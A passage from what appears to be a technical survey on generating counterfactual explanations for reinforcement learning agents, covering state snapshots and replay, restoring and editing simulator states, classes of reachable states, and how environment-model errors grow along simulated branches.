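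Loading a snapshot takes about the same time however late in the run the branch point is. The main resource snapshots need is storage. By default, Genesis World records complete frames only if each is 4 MiB or smaller, so an 80-step run could need up to 320 MiB before compression. A snapshot fails if it is incomplete or if the simulation around it has changed. Genesis World doesn't check its quick snapshots for compatibility, so loading one into a scene with different objects can corrupt the state without warning.

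Replay needs only the seed and the recorded actions, so nobody has to list the contents of the state. If the simulation repeats exactly, replay restores the queue of pending events, the solver's guesses and the hidden variables. It also restores the policy's memory if the analyst feeds the policy each observation along the way. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) uses replay to search for failures of autonomous systems, following the same trajectory back to the chosen point before exploring.

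Replay takes more steps the further a state is from the start of the episode. Branching at each of the 80 steps of a COViz drive would require 0 + 1 + … + 79 = 3,160 replayed steps to reach the branch points, in addition to the 560 steps in the branches themselves. RACCER's search may need 18,000 runs from the state it explains, and if that state is 50 steps into the episode, replay adds 900,000 steps. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, found that RACCER's running time depends mainly on how long the simulation takes to run. The tree-search version already took around an hour per explanation in a driving task.

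Replay fails if any source of randomness lacks a recorded seed. In the Atari wrapper, `reset` reseeds the generators only when the caller supplies a seed, and the Farama Foundation's *C++ Interface* sets the seed before loading the game. An early discrepancy can ruin the rest of the replay because the recorded actions stay the same even when the state differs. A practical compromise is to save a snapshot at regular intervals, such as every 20 steps, and replay at most 19 steps from the nearest earlier one.

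An analyst can also steer the simulator back to an earlier state by training a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a target state as an additional input and tries to reach it. This requires neither a snapshot nor a repeatable simulation. *First return, then explore* (2020) uses such a policy in a later version of Go-Explore. The policy has to carry out every action on the way back, so this is less efficient than loading a state, and the 2019 paper predicted that it would need much more computation. With some built-in knowledge of the games, the policy-based version still outperformed both earlier algorithms and humans at Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two of the hardest Atari games for exploration.

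A more serious weakness of steering back, for explanation, is that it may reach only a state similar to the original. Go-Explore groups similar states into cells, and exploration can start from any state in the right cell. A passenger asking about a lane change wants to know about one particular gap in the traffic, and a cell that records only the lane and approximate speed could contain many different gaps. Even if the visible variables match, the clock, the pending events and the agents' memories will usually differ, because the simulation took another route. The policy may also fail to reach the goal. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) describes Go-Explore's return phase as stopping at the goal or after a time limit, with exploration then starting from wherever the agent is. Steering back, like resetting to a normal start, is therefore better suited to estimating averages than to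 explaining one particular occasion.

### The method EARL had to add

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) had no save call to use when they applied counterfactual methods to CitiBikes, a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. They were testing their Python library, EARL, which includes three versions of RACCER and the generative method GANterfactual-RL. Their version of CitiBikes has five stations, and at each step the agent can move up to ten bikes from one station to another.

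The RACCER methods have to try different actions from the same earlier state, but CitiBikes had no way to reset to the middle of a run, so Gajcin and colleagues added a method called `set_nonstoch_state`. RACCER-Rewind depends on it especially heavily because it goes back several steps before the decision and searches for a different past that would have led to a different choice. GANterfactual-RL needs only recorded transitions and could have run without `set_nonstoch_state`.

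They also changed the environment to use a single function to produce the policy's input after each step and each reset. Without this change, a correctly restored state could still reach the policy in a different format, and that alone might lead the policy to choose another action.

The name `set_nonstoch_state` suggests that the method restores the non-random part of the state and lets chance events vary, as RACCER's replays require. Neither the name nor the stated purpose shows whether it restores pending events. The observation has 38 features. The ones the paper names include bike counts, station capacities, weather, shortages and failed returns, but not the bikes currently between stations. A method that rebuilt the simulation from the named features alone would lose these bikes.

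The paper's plausibility checks would not reveal such a loss. They require that a station hold no more bikes than its capacity, lend no more than its capacity, and have a shortage smaller than its capacity. A station whose incoming bikes have vanished can satisfy all three.

### A station restored without its incoming bikes

An invented example shows how this kind of omission can reverse an explanation. At 08:00, Park station has two bikes, and riders are bringing eight more, which they will dock at 08:10. Harbour station has six bikes and none on the way. Between 08:15 and 09:00, twelve people will want a bike at Park and ten at Harbour. The agent has six spare bikes, which it can deliver immediately, and it sends them all to Harbour.

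Two people at the Park station find no bike, and the operator asks whether the agent should have sent the spare bikes there. An analyst restores the simulation to 08:00 and runs it once with the agent's actual choice and once with the spare bikes sent to Park. However, the saved state contains only the bikes standing at the stations, so both runs leave out any bikes that were elsewhere at 08:00. The table compares the number of people left without a bike in each run.

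| State at 08:00 | Spare bikes to Harbour (what the agent did) | Spare bikes to Park |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with eight bikes on the way to Park | Park 2, Harbour 0, total 2 | Park 0, Harbour 4, total 4 |
| Incomplete, without them | Park 10, Harbour 0, total 10 | Park 4, Harbour 4, total 8 |

The agent's choice leaves two fewer people without a bike than the alternative when the simulator restores the complete state, but two more when it restores the incomplete state. The explanation based on the incomplete state therefore attributes a shortage to the delivery to Harbour, although the alternative would have made that shortage worse. The reward in EARL's version of CitiBikes subtracts 100 for each missing bike, so a real advantage of 200 points would appear as a loss of 200.

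The error changes direction if the analyst doesn't rerun the agent's own action. Comparing the two missing bikes in the record with the eight in the incomplete simulation of the alternative makes the agent's choice look better by six bikes instead of two. The explanation correctly identifies the better action but exaggerates its benefit, and the correct conclusion makes the error harder to catch. If the analyst runs both branches from the same restored state, they can at least check the simulated factual trajectory against the record.

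### Testing a restored state

That check is the basic test of state restoration:

1. During the original run, save the state at the branch point. From there on, record every action, the resulting states and rewards, and the information needed to repeat the chance events.
2. Let the simulator do something else, or start it in a new process. Otherwise a variable that the snapshot omits may still have its old value in memory, and the test will pass by accident.
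3. Load the saved state and repeat the factual actions with the same randomness.
4. Compare each step with the record, and note the first one at which any variable differs.

The first difference between the record and the restored run often shows which part of the state is missing. In the bike example, Park's stock rises from two to ten at 08:10 in the record but stays at two in the restored run. This suggests that the queue of arrivals is missing, and the difference appears before anyone has gone without a bike. A difference immediately after loading suggests that a variable is missing or that the observation is constructed differently. If the numbers agree at first and then drift apart, starting with the last digits, the solver's stored values or the numerical precision are more likely causes.

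The test is worth running again with the policy choosing the actions, because the first run takes its actions from the record and so checks only the environment. If the first run passes and the second fails, the analyst has probably not restored the policy's memory or the randomness in its choices.

A saved state can pass the test at one branch point and still be incomplete, because the test only checks variables that affect the factual trajectory, and a counterfactual trajectory may depend on others. Suppose Park has 20 docks, five of them broken, and the snapshot includes the incoming bikes but not the faults. The factual run passes because Park never holds more than ten bikes. If the agent instead sends the spare bikes to Park, 16 bikes need docks by 08:10 and only 15 docks work, but the restored simulation would dock all 16.

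Where replay is available, the analyst can detect this kind of fault by reaching the branch point twice, once by loading the snapshot and once by replaying from the start, and forcing the same alternative action each time. If the replay has matched the record up to the branch point, it contains the broken docks, so the two branches will differ when the last bike arrives. This comparison takes too much computation to run for every explanation, but the analyst can try it on a sample of branch points and alternative actions.

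Neither test shows that the simulator is accurate. When the factual trajectory comes from the simulator itself, as it did in the previous section's experiments, the tests compare the simulator with its own earlier output. A simulator in which customers always wait for a bike will pass, even if real customers walk away. Even when the simulator reproduces the factual trajectory exactly, the chance events may differ after a different action, because the changed run may use the random numbers in another order.

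## Starting from states the agent never visited

A passenger may ask about a situation that no snapshot contains, for example, whether the driverless car would still have changed lanes if a motorcycle had been alongside. The analyst then has to add the motorcycle, as AXIS does with its `add` query. Developers also need new states because an agent in service will meet situations that its training never included. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learned to drive on typical road surfaces and then has to drive on a newly paved road.

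### How an edited state goes wrong

In a normal run, each state follows from the previous one, which keeps its variables consistent. Values that an analyst enters by hand may be inconsistent. If the motorcycle overlaps the car beside it, a physics engine will usually force the two apart violently, and the driverless car will react to a crash that no rider caused. If the analyst stops a moving car by setting its speed to zero but leaves its wheels spinning, the car may lurch forward at the next step.

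The edit can also contradict the policy's memory. The agents that Witty and colleagues tested received the current frame of a video game and the three frames before it. Moving an enemy in the middle of a game would leave it in one place in the newest frame and another in the older three. Witty and colleagues avoided this by making changes before play began. Recurrent policies are harder to handle because they carry a memory from step to step. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, warn that repeated edits would not work well on such agents because of their capacity for memorisation. An analyst can clear the memory, but then the agent acts as if the episode had just begun.

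Some edits to a game's state don't last. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) watched the Atari game Amidar and concluded that its enemies probably read their positions from a fixed table. If an experimenter moves such an enemy, it jumps to the next position in the table at the next step. To send it somewhere else, the experimenter has to replace the rule that moves it.

### Four classes of state

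Witty and colleagues classify states by how an agent could end up in them. Let S be the set of states for which the environment has transition probabilities, and let α be a small positive number.

- S_reachable contains the states that at least one policy encounters with probability greater than α from a normal start.
- S_on, the on-policy states, contains those that the agent's own policy encounters with probability greater than α.
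- S_off, the off-policy states, is S_reachable without S_on.
- S_unreachable is S without S_reachable.

Anything outside S is impossible. The table applies these classes to the driverless car.

| Class of state | Example | What an explanation that starts there tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (on-policy) | Following a slowing vehicle on a motorway | How the agent behaves in normal service |
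| Reachable but improbable (off-policy) | Stationary in the middle lane, where the policy would never stop | How the agent recovers from an error or takes over from a human driver |
| Possible but unreachable | A junction layout that the training simulator never generates | Whether what the agent learned carries over to new circumstances |
| Impossible | Two vehicles in the same space | How the policy responds to that input, but nothing about any real situation |

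Unreachable states can be ordinary. Witty and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the agent starts from a fixed square and moves one column to the right at every step. The agent can never get to the upper left corner, but it could still reach the goal if it started there. *Explore-Go* (2024) describes a more practical case, in which designers draw the training and test situations from the same distribution. Many test situations are then unreachable only because the training set was finite. For example, if a car trained on 40 junctions, a forty-first is unreachable in this sense, even if it is an ordinary junction.

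Whether a state can be reached also depends on the starting point. Gajcin and Dusparic repeat the example of a loan applicant who has no Master's degree. Some people her age probably have one, but she cannot get one without growing older.

Unreachable states are harder to distinguish from impossible ones in practice, because a simulator will often compute a next state even when two cars overlap. Someone has to write down the rules that valid states obey. Gajcin and colleagues note that plausibility depends on the task and on the question the explanation answers.

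### Steering the agent somewhere new

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, wanted to show users how an agent would behave in unfamiliar states without including states it could never be in. They considered starting the simulator in random states but found it difficult to restrict these to reachable ones. Their method moves the agent there by legal actions instead:

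1. Run the agent's policy in the training environment and pause at a randomly chosen state.
2. Let a second, exploratory policy control the agent for a fixed number of steps.
3. Hand control back to the agent's own policy until the run ends.
4. Show the user a video of what the agent does after it regains control.

Frost and colleagues call the state at the handover a counterfactual state, although the agent need not choose differently there. The video shows what the agent would do if it found itself in that state. It doesn't compare two actions at a decision the agent faced, as a branch in COViz does.

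The exploratory policy should take the agent to the kinds of states it will encounter in deployment. If the starting states, the agent's policy and the environment's rules all match those in deployment, the trajectories will match too. Developers rarely know the deployment states in advance, so Frost and colleagues assume that all reachable states are equally likely and aim to cover them evenly. A developer who expects only small departures from training could restrict exploration to states near those seen in training.

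The researchers tested the method with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, using a grid world of four connected rooms. The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room, and the researchers then started it in others. Each participant watched ten videos and answered ten questions. One group saw random runs from the usual starting room. A second group also saw runs from that room, but ones that included the agent's most decisive states, where its policy strongly favoured one action. The third group saw the agent after exploration.

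| Videos shown | Picked the agent's behaviour out of three videos | Predicted whether the agent would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with the most decisive states | 15% | 64% |
| Runs after exploration | 36% | 69% |

Only the difference in the first task was statistically significant, and each group in that task had just ten people. Guessing would have produced 33%, so the participants who saw the exploratory runs barely beat chance, while the others did far worse. The method helped here mostly by not misleading people. One of the two wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded, and participants who had only seen the agent do well probably expected it to do well everywhere, a bias that Frost and colleagues also noticed informally.

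The second task used two agents, each able to succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, a participant who always answered "fail" would have scored about 75%, more than any group achieved.

Exploration was also unusually easy. Frost and colleagues wrote by hand an exploratory policy that moved the agent to a randomly chosen reachable square. This let them test whether varied states help users without also testing whether an algorithm can find such states. In a large environment, someone would have to train the exploratory policy, and it might miss whole regions.

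### Five kinds of change after training

Frost and colleagues consider five ways in which the world may differ after training, and expect their method to help with three of them:

- **Shift A, a new starting point that was reachable in training.** The method should help, because exploration can take the agent there beforehand. This is the only shift in the user study.
- **Shift B, a starting point that was unreachable in training.** The method is unlikely to help, since no sequence of actions leads there.
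- **Shift C, an unreachable state that the agent treats like a familiar one.** In their example, a piece of wall is missing from a corner of the grid. If the agent's internal representation hardly changes, it will act as it did with the wall in place, and the old videos remain informative.
- **Shift D, a change in how the environment works everywhere.** The method probably fails, because the same state and action now lead somewhere else.
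- **Shift E, a change in how the environment works in a few places.** The videos cannot warn the user about the altered places, but they can show what the agent does once one of them has sent it off course.

The difference between B and C depends on the agent, not on the size of the change. A missing piece of wall looks trivial to a person, but the developer cannot assume that it has little effect on a neural network. The developer can only find out by putting the agent in the altered state, which the steering method cannot do.

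### Small changes that stopped an agent playing

Witty and colleagues had already run that kind of test in the game Amidar. The player moves around a board of connected line segments, earns a reward for covering each segment for the first time, and loses on contact with any of five enemies. Witty and colleagues wrote Intervenidar, a version of the game in which an experimenter can set the positions of the player and enemies and the condition of each segment. The agents were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action from the pixels and choose the action with the highest estimate.

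In the tests of off-policy states, the agent took over from a human player after 100 to 900 steps, took over from a differently trained agent, or took 10 or 20 random actions before resuming its policy. The tests of unreachable states began on an altered board, with one to four enemies removed, one enemy moved along its path, a line segment added, up to four segments already marked as covered, or the player's starting position moved.

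In one example, marking one segment as covered cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though the change left the agent at least as close to finishing the level. Across the experiments, marking segments as covered and changing the agent's starting position hurt performance the most. The agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering any segments.

A low score can mean that the altered game is harder, so Witty and colleagues also trained a fresh agent on each kind of alteration. Four of these five agents earned between 74% and 94% of the normal reward, which shows that the boards they trained on were playable. The agent that trained with enemies missing earned only 14%, so a low score on that alteration could still mean that the game is harder.

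The agents also consistently overestimated how much reward they would earn from off-policy and unreachable states. In ordinary play, their estimates were only slightly off, and were too high about as often as too low. COViz ranks its branches by such estimates, so its choice of what to show the user would be least reliable in unfamiliar states.

An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much as the standard agent after human starts and on the altered boards. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) examines why training on more varied states helps, using a small grid with four training situations, each with its own background colour and starting position. The colour perfectly predicts the right action along the best routes, so an agent can learn to follow it. The correlation disappears once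 training includes all the reachable states. Their method, Explore-Go, starts every training episode with a phase of pure exploration, much as Frost and colleagues do when they make explanations. It improved performance in unreachable situations.

### Testing claims about what an agent looks at

Saliency maps colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and researchers often use them to explain agents. In 11 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents based on such maps. Forty of the claims also proposed what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

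To test claims of this kind, Atrey and colleagues edited the game state instead of the picture. Blurring pixels can produce an image that the game would never draw, but when the state is edited, the game draws the new picture by its usual rules. They used Toybox, a set of three Atari games rewritten by Tosch and colleagues, which can pause a game, export its state as data and resume from an edited version.

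The first claim was about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it, and the tunnel is bright on saliency maps. Many people concluded that the agents aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the brightness followed the tunnel inconsistently, fading when the bricks moved left and growing when they moved right.

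In a separate experiment, Tosch and colleagues removed all but one brick from a column, so that hitting the last brick would complete a tunnel, and repeated this with each brick as the one left. An agent that was trying to make tunnels should have hit the remaining brick quickly wherever it was. The agent they tested quickly cleared one column near the centre but was slower almost everywhere else, because it sent the ball to much the same places whatever the layout.

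The edited boards are unreachable states, which limits what either result can disprove. An agent might aim at the tunnels it normally makes but fail to recognise one in an unusual place. Atrey and colleagues conclude only that the hypothesis does not hold for every possible tunnel.

Their second case study was about the on-screen score in Amidar, which was often as bright as the player on the saliency map. They reset the score at intervals, randomised it, fixed it or made it count down. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was significant for only one of the four edits, so the map could not show which changes to the score would harm the agent. In the third study, they moved enemies closer to the player to test the claim that nearby enemies are brighter, and found almost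 no effect on their brightness. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

An agent may also fail because of the starting state rather than its own weaknesses. Using Toybox, Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 different angles, and the agent scored nothing when the ball started horizontally. The game has no gravity, so the ball bounced between the side walls forever without coming near a brick or the paddle, and no player could have scored.

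Toybox also only approximates the original games, whose source code is not public. Tosch and colleagues checked that agents trained in each version earned similar scores, but those agents could still have learned to behave differently.

### Editing the original games

Tosch and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their experiments were impossible in the standard Atari collection. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe a way around this limit in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The tool, HackAtari, overwrites chosen cells in the memory of the original games while they run, and it offers more than 200 variations across more than 30 games.

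Pong shows why such editing is useful. The computer opponent moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, so the two heights nearly always match. Earlier work had found that agents estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, even though saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent uses everything relevant. One HackAtari variation freezes the opponent whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. It does this by repeatedly overwriting the paddle's position, so it changes the rules of the game as well as its state. This is closer to Frost and colleagues' shift D than to their shift B.

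Blüml and colleagues chose most of their variations to make the games easier, and tested this with people. More than 120 participants practised one game each, then played the original and a variation. Scores were clearly higher on the variation for 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower for one and noticeably lower for another. Most agents did much worse on the variations. IMPALA, the strongest of the deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. The human scores rule out the possibility that the altered games were simply harder, at least for people. But this isn't a fair comparison of learning ability, since the agents had no chance to practise the variations and people bring a lifetime of other experience.

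### Choosing between steering and editing

Steering guarantees that a state is reachable in the simulator, and it keeps the positions, velocities and pending events consistent without anyone having to list them. But if the agent has a memory, that memory will contain a route the agent would not have chosen. The simulator may also permit states that are impossible in the real world.

Whether steering is enough depends on what the user needs to find out. In the coloured grid of Weltevrede and colleagues, steering could reveal that an agent follows the background colour, because some reachable squares require a different action on the same background. In Pong, steering would seldom help, because the opponent keeps following the ball wherever the exploratory policy moves the agent's paddle. Only an edit to the state can reliably separate the opponent from the ball. Steering also cannot put a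 motorcycle beside the driverless car if the simulated traffic contains none.

Leaving out states the agent could not reach during training can remove the cases a developer most needs to see, since some of those states may arise after deployment. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how narrow the reachable set can be. The researchers trained an agent on 40 starting states, then created reachable tests by moving the agent within the same layouts. Changing the layout made a test unreachable. Similarly, if someone moved a wall, a delivery robot would be in a state it could not have reached during training.

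The two approaches can be combined. Once an exploratory policy has reached a useful state, the analyst can save that state and restore it before trying each action to be compared. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a similar combination "hybrid resets" and rank it as the strongest form of access they consider apart from arbitrary initialisation. If the question requires an unreachable state, the analyst can start from the nearest saved one and change a single variable. Witty and colleagues recommend changing one component at a time because off-policy states usually differ from normal ones in several ways, which makes it hard to tell which difference caused the agent to fail.

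## How errors in the environment model change the explanation

Even when a simulation starts in exactly the right state, everything that happens next depends on the environment model. If the model gets other drivers' reactions slightly wrong, the errors build up as the branch runs. How much they distort the explanation depends mainly on how long the branch is and how often the forced action appeared in the model's training data.

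### How small errors accumulate

Suppose the model starts at the correct branch point and runs for k steps. At each step, the total variation distance between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For example, if the true chance that the driver behind brakes is 5%, the model gives 4%, and the two agree on everything else, the distance is 0.01.

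Let e be the largest such distance for any state and action, and let every reward lie between 0 and R. A limit on the error in the expected return then follows:

1. The starting state is correct, so the reward for the forced action is correct too.
2. Imagine running the model and the real environment side by side, with their chance events paired so that they agree as often as possible. While both are in the same state, they move to different states with probability at most e per step.
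3. After t steps, the probability that they have separated is therefore at most te.
4. Rewards in separated runs differ by at most R, so the expected reward after t steps is off by at most teR.
5. Adding these errors for t = 0 to k − 1 gives a total of at most eRk(k − 1)/2.

COViz's branches have k = 7 steps, so with e = 0.01 and R = 1, the limit is 0.21. For k = 100, it is 49.5. The longer branch has about 14 times as many steps, but its limit is more than 200 times as large. A branch of 100 steps can earn at most 100, so an error of 49.5 would be about half the possible range.

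This result is the fixed-length version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. The usual version discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step and bounds the error by eRγ/(1 − γ)². Because 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective horizon, this bound also grows with roughly the square of the length. If the model also mispredicts each reward by up to some amount, the error this adds grows only in proportion to the length.

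The lemma's worst-case limit is higher than it needs to be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the standard proof effectively lets the two runs separate again after they have separated. The probability that they are still together after t steps is at least (1 − e)^t, which reduces the limit to R[k − (1 − (1 − e)^k)/e]. The table uses e = 0.01 and R = 1.

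| Steps k | Largest possible return | Standard limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 30 | 4.35 | 3.97 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |

No general formula can improve on the last column, because Lobel and Parr constructed an example that reaches the limit. Their example is like a machine that earns 1 at every step and never fails, while the model gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. Over 100 steps the machine earns 100, but the model predicts 63.4. In most environments, model errors have a smaller effect. For example, a simulated driver who brakes for no reason may be back at the right speed a few seconds later.

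The worst-case e can also come from a part of the environment that the branch never enters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes inside the model. So a traffic model that simulates roundabouts badly can still be reliable for a branch on a motorway.

### Comparing two branches

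The claim that one action was better than another depends on two predicted returns, and both may be wrong. If the model overestimates one branch and underestimates the other, the errors add up. The lemma therefore guarantees the claim only if the predicted gap is larger than the two error limits combined. For seven steps with e = 0.01, the gap must exceed about 0.41. For 100 steps, it must exceed 73 out of a possible 100, which few real decisions would satisfy. Lobel and Parr find the same doubling in policy choice, where a policy chosen with an approximate model can fall short of the best one by up to twice the error limit.

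An analyst could avoid one of the two errors by comparing the simulated alternative with the recorded trajectory, which contains no model error. But the recorded trajectory is a single run affected by chance, while the model predicts an average. If the driverless car happened to meet three green lights after changing lanes, the analyst would attribute the time saved by the lights to the lane change.

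Simulating both branches also lets some errors cancel. In the example from the first section, the journey takes 52 seconds on average if the car keeps its lane and 43 if it changes. If the model adds five seconds to every journey, it predicts 57 and 48, and the difference is still nine seconds. Comparing the simulated 57 with a recorded 43 would give a difference of 14 seconds. Errors don't cancel if the model is wrong about only one branch. A model that leaves out the merging vehicle might predict 40 seconds for keeping the lane. The explanation would then favour keeping the lane, the wrong action, whether the 43 seconds for changing lanes was simulated or recorded.

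A third option is to predict the alternative by editing the recorded outcome. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) does this with "counterfactual world models", which receive the traffic that occurred and predict only what the other action would have changed, whereas an ordinary model has to predict the traffic from scratch. Kim and colleagues show that editing is easier to learn when the environment is hard to predict but the effects of the action are simple. They also prove that if the model is wrong only about how often chance events occur, the error can cancel completely, because the method can infer the event from the record and reuse it, but errors about the action's effects remain.

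They tested the approach on Chrome Dino, a game in which a dinosaur jumps over randomly generated obstacles. On a pixel measure, the obstacles the models predicted for a different action differed from the recorded ones by 2.34 with editing and 9.57 without it. The measure favours editing because the ordinary model isn't given the recorded outcome and so can't determine which new obstacle appeared, but an explanation of a particular jump needs that information.

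### The actions a policy avoids

Counterfactual questions tend to be about the actions for which a learned model has the least data. A policy that nearly always changes lanes behind a slowing vehicle produces thousands of records of lane changes but hardly any of staying in the lane, which is what the passenger is asking about.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as undefined for any combination of state and action that the data don't contain. Many different models therefore fit the data equally well. For combinations that do occur, a standard upper bound on the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. If the logs contain 10,000 lane changes in some situation and 25 cases of staying in the lane, the bound for staying is 20 times as large as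 the bound for changing lanes.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two slot machines, where the data contain plays of only one. They trained 100 models on the same data and found that the models' predictions were similar for the played machine but varied about ten times as much for the other. Any one model would still have given a definite number for the unplayed machine.

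The shortage of data can last beyond the forced action. COViz lets the policy choose again after one step, but the car is then in a position the policy would normally have avoided, where even its usual actions may be rare in the logs. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect by training a model on data from one policy and testing it on increasingly different ones. The error rose with the difference, though more slowly when the model had more training data. The paper's upper bound on the error in the return includes a term for the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a similar result. If the explanation forces an action that the data-collecting policy never took, that difference reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

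Errors in the environment model still matter when a counterfactual is made by editing a recorded outcome. Kim and colleagues give an upper bound on the average error that grows with the square root of κ, the largest factor by which any input is more likely in the new branches than in the training data. A situation that is 100 times as common in the branches as in the training data therefore makes the bound ten times as large.

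The few examples of an avoided action may also be misleading. The car may have stayed behind slowing vehicles only when the next lane was full. Heavy traffic would then have caused the delay on those journeys, but in a model without a variable for traffic density, the delay will appear to come from staying in the lane. An explanation based on that model will exaggerate the benefit of changing lanes. More logs from the same policy won't correct this error.

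### Searching for a striking counterfactual

An explanation usually shows only the most interesting of many branches, and selecting them this way makes the model's errors more likely to appear in the explanation. Suppose a model compares keeping the lane with changing it at 80 points on a journey, and the true difference is nine seconds at every point. If the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of two seconds, the largest of the 80 estimates will be about 14 seconds on average. An explanation that shows that branch will therefore overstate the difference by about five seconds on average. The overstatement is smaller when neighbouring points share some of their errors, as they usually do, and larger when the search covers thousands of branches.

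The same problem arises when agents are trained inside learned models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it model exploitation and notes that it may get worse the more an agent plans inside a flawed model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a model that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition. An optimiser can learn to go through that transition repeatedly, and a search for counterfactuals can exploit it too. If a traffic model lets cars pass through each other in one rare configuration, a search for the fastest alternative is likely to find it, and the explanation will present an impossible route as one the agent should have taken.

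An analyst can keep one learned model's errors from inflating the estimate for a selected branch by searching in that model, then estimating the branch again in a second model trained on separate data. Both models can still share errors that come from how the data was collected.

Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator with two competing algorithms. One searches for the policy whose predicted return differs most from its real return, and the other changes the simulator to reduce that difference. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, prediction error in the regions that mattered most for decisions fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method needs new data from the real environment wherever the search finds a fault, so it can't repair a model when only old logs are available.

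### How quickly errors grow in practice

Total variation treats all wrong states as equally wrong, however close they are to the true state. For positions and speeds, the distance between the predicted and true states is often more informative. Suppose each prediction adds an error of up to ε, and the environment multiplies existing errors by up to L at every step. After H steps the error is at most ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1), a form of the result that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. With ε = 1 millimetre and L = 1.1, the bound is less than a centimetre after seven steps and about 138 metres after 100. With L = 0.9, the error never exceeds a centimetre, because the environment shrinks existing errors by at least 10% at every step.

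Early work responded by keeping rollouts short. Janner and colleagues started many brief rollouts from recorded states, as COViz does, instead of running a few long ones from the beginning, but they used them to train an agent. Taken literally, their first analysis implied that the best rollout length was zero, meaning no use of the model. They could justify longer rollouts only after measuring how well the model predicted the effects of new policies.

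Ni and colleagues have since used much longer rollouts, commonly 64 to 512 steps. Their models use layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network at every step and limits how far one prediction can move the state. In a test with a simulated two-legged runner, predictions without it began to diverge after around ten steps, while those with it stayed bounded. The method also ends a rollout where the predictions of the 100 models differ more than they do anywhere in the training data. An explanation that used this cut-off would leave some questions unanswered, but it would not continue a branch after the model had become unreliable.

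These results support using the rollouts in explanations less than they appear to, because Ni and colleagues mainly judged the rollouts by how well the resulting agent performed. An agent can learn a good policy from many flawed trajectories, but the answer to a passenger's question depends on one or two particular trajectories being right.

Accuracy over a few steps also does not reliably predict accuracy over many. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of learned model on tasks without randomness or hidden variables. Each model saw ten real steps and then predicted the next 90 from its own output. One of them, MoSim, learns equations of motion. Its mean squared error on a rotating object was about 0.0000001, compared with 0.0012 for the next best model, but it had the largest error of the four on the game Pong. Over longer predictions, MoSim's low initial error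 grew exponentially, while the other models' errors changed less. In a task with a spinning object, errors eventually fell, probably because the object came to rest.

Compressing the state before predicting can slow the growth of prediction error. *SkyJEPA* (2026) does this for four-rotor drones. Around the thirtieth step, each further prediction added about 0.06 to its error in position and orientation, compared with 0.14 for the comparison model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes methods that periodically correct a long prediction using new observations. These are less useful for counterfactuals because nobody can observe a branch that never happened.

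In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially even if the equations are exactly right. Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, studied the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. They generated noisy observations, estimated the hidden states and chance events behind them, and asked what would have happened if one starting coordinate had been larger by 0.0001. With the true parameters, the predictions diverged from the reference trajectory at around step 500. With estimated parameters, they diverged at around step 300, and with parameters drawn from the range of plausible values, at around step 10.

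The reference trajectory contained no noise, so it would eventually have separated even from a perfect reconstruction of the noisy run. The separation at step 500 is therefore weak evidence about the method, but the much earlier separations show the effect of not knowing the parameters exactly. For logistic growth, a non-chaotic system that levels off, predictions stayed close to the reference when the parameters were known or only slightly wrong.

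Even if road traffic isn't chaotic like the Lorenz system, one car braking late can change which cars reach a junction together. An analyst may then be unable to say where each vehicle would have been five minutes later, but may still be able to compare average journey times over many simulated runs, because an average can be stable when individual trajectories are not.

### Why matching the record is not enough

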